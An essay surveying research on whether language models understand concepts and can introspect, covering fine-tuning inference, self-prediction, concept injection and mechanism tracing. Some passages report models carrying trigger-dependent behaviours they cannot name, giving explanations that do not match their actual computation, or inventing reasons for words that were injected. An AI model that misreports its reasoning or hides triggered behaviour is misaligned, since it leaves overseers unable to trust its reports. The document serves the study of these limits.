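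The training text never stated that "City 50337" was Paris, so the model must also have used what it learned from the distances to name the city. GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris, so treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris was plausibly the easiest way to predict the distances. In that case, the model could attach the new name to a concept it already had, without building a new description of its knowledge.

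The model did badly at estimating distances to cities within 2,000 km, probably because it had not practised giving such short distances. It had some access to what it had learned, since it could name the city, which was a new task, but it could not handle every case of its original task of estimating distances.

Putting the examples in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning on them. Given up to 200 examples and no chance to write out its reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. Models usually do more with facts in a prompt than with facts from fine-tuning, but here no single fact contained the answer. During training, the model could combine the evidence gradually over thousands of examples.

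Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on the inputs and outputs of arithmetic functions, such as f(19) = 6. This example fits both "subtract 13" and "divide by 3 and round down", but adding f(30) = 10 rules out subtraction. The models saw each pair in a separate document and could later write definitions for most of the simple functions. They could also work out an input from an output, although they had seen the pairs only in the opposite order. They had more trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition.

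In a harder version, the outputs came from a mixture of two functions, and neither had a name. Models learned to produce the right mixture of outputs almost perfectly, but identified the two functions only a little better than chance. This would fit Dennett's view that labels help with reasoning. But a mixture is also harder to identify than a single function, so the lack of names may not be the main reason the models did poorly.

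### Describing learned behaviour

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a model's own tendencies. They fine-tuned models to prefer risky options without describing this preference in the training examples. When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as willing to take risks. Models trained to write insecure code similarly described their code as insecure.

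Some of their models showed a particular behaviour only when the prompt contained a trigger. These models could sometimes tell that their behaviour depended on a hidden condition, but could not normally state the trigger. This resembles the trouble models have with reversing facts, because training had taught them to go from the trigger to the behaviour but not the reverse.

A general word such as "bold" could be a lucky match, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report precise preferences. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character chose the option with the higher score, where

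score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each a is a feature of the option, such as ceiling height, and each w is how much the character cares about it, from −100 to 100. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and each feature runs from 0 to 1. A flat with a height of 0.9 and an area of 0.8 scores 72 − 32 = 40 on these two features. A flat with a height of 0.5 and an area of 0.1 scores 40 − 4 = 36, so if the other features are equal, Macbeth takes the first flat.

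The researchers picked the weights at random, so they could not be guessed from common sense. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights from new choices the models made, and asked the models in separate conversations to report the weights. The table gives the correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

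| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The highest correlation researchers had found for people reporting their own weights was about 0.80. Practice also improved the models' reports about preferences they had before any of this training, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

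Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models looked inward. Fine-tuning on choices might instead have given the models a tendency to report matching weights, without the reports depending on whatever produces the choices. To help settle this, researchers could change the weights inside the model and check whether both its choices and its reports change.

Of the four combinations, the one in which a model both uses a rule and states it gives the access view its best evidence, provided that the model could not have copied the statement. The ability view gives credit for both performances, whether or not they are connected. The internal-structure view still requires finding the structure behind them, since none of these experiments shows that a model uses the rule it states to predict distances or make choices.

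### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Teachers often ask for a definition to check whether a student has understood a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works only because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will get both the definition and the poem wrong, so asking for the definition reveals the mistake.

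"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" represents a person's interpretation of a concept as a function f, where f(x) = 1 if the person counts x as a correct use or description of the concept and f(x) = 0 if not. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions is a "keystone" if any person who agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it on everything else. A language model might agree with f* on the same questions and still differ from it elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

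"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of their definitions correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong about whether an example fitted the concept in 27.5% of cases. They also failed 40% of the time both when writing an example that met certain conditions and when editing one.

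The paper's first figure, 55%, is double the measured error rate. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the rate to make pure guessing score 100%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the doubled figure estimates how often it guesses. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. Its author halves all three figures, but the researchers had doubled only the first, so the 40% failure rates stand.

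The post's other objections are stronger. The researchers did not give people the same tasks, so nobody knows how often a person with a correct definition would fail them. Some of the psychology examples were Reddit posts that experts had labelled for biases. A model whose answer differs from these labels may be making a debatable judgment about a person's reasoning rather than misusing the concept.

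In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it did not. The model could use the rule to judge a rhyme but not to produce one. This case falls between the two left-hand cells of the table, which fits Rozin's idea of degrees of access better than a division into real and fake understanding.

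### Disagreeing with one's own answer

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models misunderstood a concept consistently or used it inconsistently. They had a model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent with what it had been asked to write 32% of the time, compared with 1.5% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason in writing.

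Another test began with an exam question that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them and marked its own answers. One question was about two people: the first person's father's grandfather and the second person's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model answered that the two people were third cousins, which is right because they share great-great-grandparents, but then marked that answer wrong.

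The researchers count a mistake in either answering or marking as misunderstanding, and report an average score of 0.62, again doubled. This is a harsh measure. If a model answered and marked correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, it would disagree with itself in

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

of cases, which gives a doubled score of 0.36. That was the lowest score of any model tested. Most teachers would say that a student who was right nine times out of ten understood the subject fairly well.

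### Whether people do the same

A correct definition does not guarantee understanding in people either. The children who broke the principles of arithmetic they had recited are a counterexample to the view of Mancoridis and colleagues that combinations like GPT-4o's are impossible for a person. People may, however, fail in this way less often than these models did.

People are also poor judges of what they can explain. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked and rate themselves again. The ratings fell, because many participants had discovered gaps in their understanding while writing. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories.

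They suggested that people confuse what they can work out while looking at a device with what they remember about it. Someone closing a zip can see how its teeth fit together, and may mistake this for already knowing how the mechanism works.

The experiment shows that feeling able to explain something is weak evidence of being able to explain it. Trying to write the explanation is a better test, and the failures are informative because the participants used their own words. Someone who had memorised a textbook account of zips could pass without understanding it. The participants were not using a rule they could not state, since people can close a zip without knowing how it works.

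### Producing something and judging it

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, report a different mismatch. They proposed that models get better at producing expert-looking work than at understanding it, whereas people usually need to understand something before they can produce it. If g measures how well someone produces an answer and u how well they understand such answers, the claim is that

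if g(person) = g(model), then u(person) − u(model) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large gap. The researchers measured understanding by asking models to choose the right answer from several options, or to answer questions about text they had just written.

"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On ten of these, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a set of options. The gap grew when the wrong options were harder to tell from the right one. On a task about summaries of news articles, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time with easy options and 19% with hard ones, while people did about equally well with both. GPT-4 also wrote a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, but when asked about the story, it answered that they had sketched only one design.

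The comparison with people is weaker than the formula suggests, because the people who wrote the original answers were not the ones who rated them and took the multiple-choice tests. The results therefore do not show that someone who writes a good summary can also choose one. The researchers also assumed, without testing it, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

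The paradox also does not hold for every task. GPT-4o recognised that a word did not rhyme after failing to produce one that did, and the models that Gekhman and colleagues studied ranked answers better when judging them than when generating them. Neither ability reliably comes with the other, so a model's success at one is poor evidence that it can use the same knowledge for both. The experiment also did not test whether models can state a rule, since no model had to say what makes a summary good.

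### Whether the problem persists

All of these models are now old. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an analysis of academic tests of AI, found that the typical paper tests a model almost one generation behind the best available at the time. The figures from Mancoridis and West and their colleagues therefore apply only to the models they tested, and current models may fail much less often.

More recent work has found similar gaps, though often in older models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), whose title reverses Dennett's phrase, describes models that could explain how to compare decimals but did not reliably compare them correctly. Claude Sonnet 4's explanation even included a correct comparison of 9.90 and 9.11 as an example.

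*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested whether a model does better when the prompt states the rule. A Llama model from 2024 had to say whether all the numbers in a list were positive, with instructions to assume they were, read from left to right and change its answer if it found a counterexample. This helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists got longer. The model resembles Wittgenstein's pupil, who continued a series correctly up to 1000 and then went wrong. But a person might also lose their place in a long list, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they had misunderstood the instruction.

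*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models apply what they recognise about other people's minds. A model might correctly say that a shopper does not know that a closed packet contains mouldy crisps, then predict that the shopper will complain about them. On one set of such stories, a Llama model identified what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions about their behaviour. The gap almost disappeared on another set, and on a third a Qwen model did better at one kind of application than at recognition. The gap evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

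A high score can also hide the mismatch. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* gives an example from a 2026 study of AI research agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had to choose a method for an economics problem. It found the original paper and noted that the method was "well-defined" and replicable, but then used China's share of production instead of the paper's index. Its conclusion happened to point in the right direction, so it received full marks. This is a single case, but it shows why researchers need to check which rule a system used as well as whether its answer was right.

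### What a statement is worth

When a model defines a concept and then misapplies it, the definition is evidence that the model can define the concept. On the ability view, whether it also understands the concept depends on what else it can do, and failing 40% of simple uses counts heavily against it. On the internal-structure view, separate mechanisms may produce the definition and the examples, and one may be much better than the other. On the access view, the definition is a label that other processes are not using, so the model either doesn't understand the concept or understands it only as far as its successful uses support.

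Definitions of a haiku appear in many texts, so a model can learn to repeat one without connecting it to any poem. The statement "City 50337 is Paris" appears in no text, so a model can produce it only by using what it learned from the distances. This makes the statement better evidence of access to knowledge than a perfect definition of a haiku.

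## Whether a language model knows itself better than an outsider does

A model's accurate self-report may rest on evidence that anyone could use. Psychologists had already faced this problem with people, and one solution was to compare people's accounts of themselves with outsiders' guesses.

### Reasons that an observer could have guessed

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

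In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did a word-association task. Those who had learned this pair were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of these explanations may have been right, because about half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway.

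Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause. If so, an observer who was not there should give the same answers. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by varying five facts in a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Women who read the application judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected each judgment. Observers who had not read it guessed how such facts would affect such judgments. The table shows how closely the readers' reports correlated with the observers' guesses and with the facts' true effects.

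| Judgment | Reports and observers' guesses | Reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than one from an observer with a general description of the situation.

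*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that similarity to observers is a confounded measure, because someone who really looks inward will agree with an observer using common sense whenever common sense is correct. This is a fair point about the intelligence judgments, but it doesn't explain the liking judgments as well, since readers and observers made the same mistakes there. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study tested the wrong thing, because introspection concerns the process of deciding, not its psychological causes. A shopper might know that they compared the fabrics and settled on the last pair without knowing why it appealed to them.

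Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they did not claim that people could never be accurate. They also allowed that people have private information. Someone explaining why they enjoyed a party may guess that they liked the guests, then check that their worst enemies were not there. An outsider could not make this check, but the check does not show how the enjoyment came about. A fair comparison has to give the outsider the same evidence.

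### Predicting one's own answers

Researchers can come closer to this with language models, because they can train a second model on a record of what the first one does. The test of privileged access is whether

accuracy of A predicting A − accuracy of B predicting A

is greater than zero when both models have had the same training on A's behaviour.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. One task was to predict the second character of the answer a model would give to a prompt. If Llama would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The models trained on 30,000 such examples, then made predictions about sets of prompts not in the training data, without being allowed to write out any reasoning.

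| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so a lack of ability probably does not explain the gap. Its accuracy levelled off at about 35% even when it was given more examples.

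Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Llama would internally work out its answer, "Fuji", and then take the second letter, a two-step calculation like those in the tests of combined facts. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. For example, when they predicted the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than if they had always given the most common answer. They also had no advantage over other models at predicting whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

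Self-simulation is access in Rozin's sense, because the process that answers questions about letters uses the process that continues sentences. Whether it is introspection is less clear. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but for introspection they also require the model to represent its own states as states. They compare self-simulation to judging whether a review is positive. A model uses its activations for that task, as it does for every other, but we don't conclude that it is examining them.

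### How similarity distorts the comparison

A model can also describe itself more accurately than an outsider can, even if nothing inside it connects its reports to what they describe. Suppose that model A was trained on British texts and model B on American ones. When asked which of two sentences is better English, A answers based on the British grammar books in its training data. Its answers will match the probabilities it assigns to the sentences better than they match B's, because A's probabilities also come from British texts.

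A better outsider is therefore a model that resembles A as closely as possible. Song and colleagues' study of grammar included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, as well as models from the same family and unrelated ones. They dropped the sentence pairs on which nearly all the models agreed, which left 294, and measured how well each model's answers predicted every model's probabilities.

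Models predicted each other better when they were more similar. After the researchers accounted for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. If anything, the match with its own was slightly worse than similarity alone would predict.

Song and colleagues found no advantage even when the models only had to choose the next word. This matters because judging a whole sentence involves the probability of every word in it, which might be too much for a model to simulate. They also found no advantage with nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, where the models could not agree simply by all being right.

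If a model and the outsider it is compared with assign almost the same probabilities, an accurate report about one is also accurate about the other, so the test could miss real introspective access. This is less of a worry because the study also included less similar pairs, which left more room for a model to show an advantage in reporting on itself.

Training may explain why the two studies reached different results. Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves, and the models that Binder and colleagues tested were also poor at it before training, when GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.6%. Training may have built a missing connection between the models' self-reports and what those reports describe. Some of the models' advantage over outsiders could still come from similarity, since Llama and GPT-4o are very different models.

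Another experiment by Binder and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its behaviour on other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour. The fine-tuning could have changed the behaviour and the predictions separately, but that would not obviously explain why both moved in the same direction.

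### Clues in the text

The dispute over temperature shows how an accurate report can come from public evidence. A language model's temperature is a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. If one word is p times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it is

p^(1/T)

times as probable. A word that is four times as probable as its rival becomes 16 times as probable at a temperature of 0.5, but only twice as probable at a temperature of 2. Low temperatures therefore produce predictable text and high ones produce strange text. The model has no direct access to the setting.

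Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low", and at a high temperature it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan counted this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer. They did not measure how often the model was right.

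In reply, Song and colleagues asked four newer models to write factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged the temperature behind their own sentences no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

Song and colleagues conclude that introspection has to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with unlimited resources could copy the model and examine every activation. Comșa and Shanahan can answer that human introspection would also fail this test under some theories, which hold that people work out their own states much as they work out other people's. Nisbett and Wilson believed something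 close to this. The two sides agree about what the models did in the elephant example but disagree about whether to call it introspection. The stricter definition is the useful one for anyone who wants to learn something from a model that they could not learn by reading its output.

Public clues can also explain success in tests that appear to require a model to look inside itself. In one such test, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, then gave the model examples from each group and asked it to sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers matched the model's accuracy using only the input words, before the model had processed them. In another version of the test, the groups had matched whether a sentence described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues used groups that were still defined by activations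 but unrelated to meaning, the model did little better than if it had always named the larger group. This shows that the original success was no evidence that the model can access its activations, but it does not prove that the model cannot, because an arbitrary pattern may be hard to learn from examples.

### Training models to explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested reports about what happens inside a model. In one task, they replaced some of a model's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of". Another model, the explainer, had to predict whether this would change the first model's answer, and to what. In a second task, it had to predict the effect of removing a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question.

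The table shows how often explainers got everything right about the model Qwen3-8B. The trained Qwen explainer started as a copy of that model.

| Explainer | Swapped activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 54% | 58% |

The untrained model's poor scores suggest that it had little usable knowledge of how it produced its answers. After training, it had a clear advantage over Llama.

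A third task suggests where such an advantage comes from. Li and colleagues gave explainers a pattern of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and asked what kind of text would produce it. On ordinary activations, Llama's own descriptions scored 50 out of 100 and Qwen's scored 21. But the older Llama 3 8B, a separate model with similar activations, scored 49. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 13, or 34 if the researchers first trained a translation between its activations and the smaller model's. The explainers evidently did well because their activations were similar to those of Llama 3.1 8B, and being the same model added little or nothing. The researchers also supplied the relevant pattern, so the explainer only had to interpret a state, not find it.

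Other results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's answers, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage by measuring how much explanations of a model's answer helped other models predict what that model would do. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models that had given the same answer. This held even for Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning before they answer. However, the outside explanations always came from a different family of models, so similarity may explain the advantage.

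A model's advantage over outsiders almost disappears when the subject is its general tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with how each model behaved. The predictions had a fit of 0.27 with a model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, where 0 means no relation. The average of several other models' self-predictions fitted a model's behaviour better than its own self-predictions did, though averaging helps by reducing random errors. When describing themselves, the models seem to have mostly described language models in general, much as the readers of the job application described how people in general form opinions.

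### How a model adds 36 and 59

Comparing a model with outsiders shows whether its report contains private information, but not what produced its answer. In a few cases, researchers have found the mechanism and can check the report against it directly. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately.

They found two sets of calculations running side by side. One estimates the sum at somewhere around 92. The other uses only the last digits and applies what is in effect a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for instance, 95 is the only possibility that ends in 5.

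When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The mechanism they found doesn't carry a 1. As with the order of adjectives, Claude could have learned the skill and the explanation separately.

This resembles the stockings study, except that here we can see the true cause. Anyone who has been to school could have given the same explanation without knowing anything about Claude. The explanation is defensible as a reply, because people who ask "How did you get that?" often want to know how to do the sum, but it is still a poor guide to the mechanism. It could be true of a model that writes out the schoolbook steps before answering, because that model would then use the carried 1 it had written.

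The researchers also found the hidden method's component for last digits at work outside explicit sums, for example when the model predicted the year of a journal from its volume number. The model can therefore use this knowledge in several tasks, but not to explain its arithmetic.

### Computation that a decision and its report share

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) proposes a criterion that does not depend on an outsider. If a model's report about a decision comes from whatever produced that decision, the two should use some of the same parts of the model.

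They used a task from Plunkett and colleagues' earlier work, in which a model learns to choose products for characters who give hidden weights to the products' features. They trained Qwen3-32B only on choices, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Early in training, its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated only 0.25 with those its choices implied. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The reports improved much more than the choices, although the model was never trained to report weights.

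The researchers suspected that the knowledge had moved between layers. They removed what training had added to successive layers and found that the later version depended on layers five or six places earlier. They then tried a smaller model with 40 layers, which had learned to choose well but not to report accurately. When they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much better. One explanation is that the processes that put things into words can use only what earlier layers have worked out. A preference stored in too late a layer can still affect the model's choice, but comes too late for a report to use.

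To measure sharing, Atkinson and colleagues trained small sets of additional weights, each for one new character, on top of the early and late versions. They estimated how much every part of these additions mattered to the choice and to the report. With the two lists of scores written as d and r, the similarity is

(d · r) ÷ (‖d‖ × ‖r‖)

which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the two lists are unrelated. Three parts with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for the choice and 2, 1 and 0 for the report would give 1. If only the third part mattered to the report, the result would be 0.

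All of the models chose well, but the average similarity was 0.34 for the 32 that reported accurately and 0.08 for the 32 that did not. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most to one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed between a twelfth and an eighth as many parts as the others to recover a given share of the full effect.

Atkinson and colleagues switched parts of a network on and off to test for a shared circuit, much as an injury might reveal one in an animal. Their criterion suits the access view well because it is whether two processes use the same knowledge. The test could also reveal that an accurate report is unconnected to the decision, a possibility Plunkett and colleagues could not rule out in their own models. Lindsey's concept injection, which adds a known pattern to a model's activations, is another way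 to test for such a connection.

The method is not yet good enough to judge a single model, because the scores of the two groups overlapped and low similarity is only weak evidence against a report. All the accurate models were built on the same late version and all the inaccurate ones on the same early version, so another difference between those versions might have contributed to the difference in scores. The researchers also chose a task with five weights and a known answer, and nobody knows whether the same sign would appear in a model explaining why it recommended a medical treatment.

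### Knowing whether one knows

Much of the research on self-knowledge in models concerns a simpler report, whether the model knows the answer to a question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models could judge fairly well how likely their own answers were to be right. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. According to Binder and colleagues, this training carried over to some new kinds of question, and the models were generally better at predicting their own knowledge than another model's.

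A model is well calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for other percentages. This does not require introspection. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions about capital cities right and 30% of questions about minor footballers. If it gives 90% confidence for every capital and 30% for every footballer, it is perfectly calibrated, even if it cannot tell which capitals it will get wrong. Anyone with its past results could give the same figures.

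Other cues, available from outside the model, could improve on this. Questions with rare names tend to be hard for every model, which may be why other models' failures predicted Xia and colleagues' tip-of-the-tongue cases better than probes did. A model could also answer the same question several times and check how often its answers agree, but an outsider could run the same check.

Binder and colleagues' self-prediction experiment included a more demanding test of calibration. If a model asked for an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". The training examples contained only the model's most likely answer, not the probabilities. On one such task, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average error in its probabilities from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, while GPT-4o trained on the same examples of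 Llama's behaviour averaged 21.3. Llama's estimates evidently reflected something that was not in the examples. Llama still may not have represented its own uncertainty, because an uncertain simulation of its answer would produce uncertain predictions by itself.

Current models differ widely in how often they admit to not knowing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

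A low rate is useful to anyone relying on the answers, but it can come from caution alone. A model that would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all might decline 80 at random and answer the other 20, getting 10 right and 10 wrong. Of the 90 questions it did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 10, so its rate is 11%, although it has no knowledge of what it knows. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because a model may be able to tell that it is guessing but have learned that attempts are rewarded more than refusals.

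One could separate self-knowledge from caution by making each model answer the questions it had declined. If it got far fewer of these right than of the ones it had chosen to answer, it would have had some way of telling which questions it was more likely to answer correctly. A second model, trained on the first one's past results, could try to pick out the same questions. If the second model did this equally well, the first model's refusals would be no better evidence of introspection than the readers' correct reports about intelligence.

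## Whether a language model can detect and name its own internal states

A model's reports about its internal states are hard to check when nobody knows what those states are. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem by putting a known state into a model and then asking the model about it, a technique Lindsey called concept injection.

### How concept injection works

To find the pattern for bread, a researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations in one layer just before it answers. These activations also reflect things that have nothing to do with bread, such as the fact that someone has made a request. The researcher therefore does the same with many other words and subtracts the average:

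pattern for bread = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

Suppose that three of a layer's thousands of activations are 5, 2 and 1 for bread, and that they average 3, 2 and 2 for the other words. Subtracting the averages gives the pattern 2, 0 and −1. The researcher multiplies this pattern by a chosen strength and adds it to the same layer while the model processes a different text. At a strength of 2, activations of 1, 4 and 3 would become 5, 4 and 1.

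In this second text, the researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. The text doesn't mention bread. The injection starts just before the question and continues while the model answers. On control trials, the researcher asks the same question without injecting anything.

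Lindsey used another model to judge the answers. A trial counted as a success if the answer was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a strong injection can make a model talk about the injected concept, and the model could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. In one failed trial, the answer began as a denial, mentioned "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

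### Four criteria, and how well Claude met them

Lindsey set four criteria for calling a report introspective.

| Criterion | Requirement | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | A model claims knowledge it does not have |
| Grounding | If the state were different, the report would be too | A model says it is a transformer because training taught it to |
| Internality | The model does not infer the state from its own output | A model notices that its earlier answers were strange |
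| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it says so | A model starts with "I am thinking about" and an injected pattern pushes it to add "love" |

A report that meets the first three criteria comes close to introspection as defined earlier. The fourth criterion is stricter, and Lindsey had only indirect evidence for it. An injected pattern for bread can easily make a model say "bread", but it isn't obvious how the pattern could make the model say that it detects an injected thought.

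Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best, so success would be rarer at other settings. None of Anthropic's released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

The model usually failed to detect weak injections, and with very strong ones it rambled about the concept or produced garbled text. Sometimes it denied detecting a thought that clearly influenced its response. After an injection of "ocean", for instance, it followed its denial with "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

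One alternative explanation is that injections make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.

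Among the other Claude models, success did not depend strongly on general ability. Models that had completed only the main phase of training did no better than chance, because they often reported thoughts on control trials too. Some of the versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests also gave many false alarms, though a few did better than the released versions.

In another experiment, Lindsey made Opus 4.1 appear to have said an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. It usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for bread before the word appeared, the model more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread only after the word, did not have this effect. The model was apparently comparing the word with its earlier activations. This ability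 depended on a different layer from the first ability, so Lindsey suspects that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to examine themselves.

### Detecting a change and naming it

To succeed in Lindsey's experiment, a model must both notice that something has changed and name it. Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that these abilities are separate. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each result, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its usable answers but named the right concept in only 14%. The corresponding figures for Llama were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials.

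When Qwen named the wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The other wrong answers tended to be common, pleasant, concrete words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong answers would probably include more near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

Three further results point the same way:

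- When the researchers made the model say the concept word before the question, correct naming improved more than detection did.
- When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected about as many injections as before, but at later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
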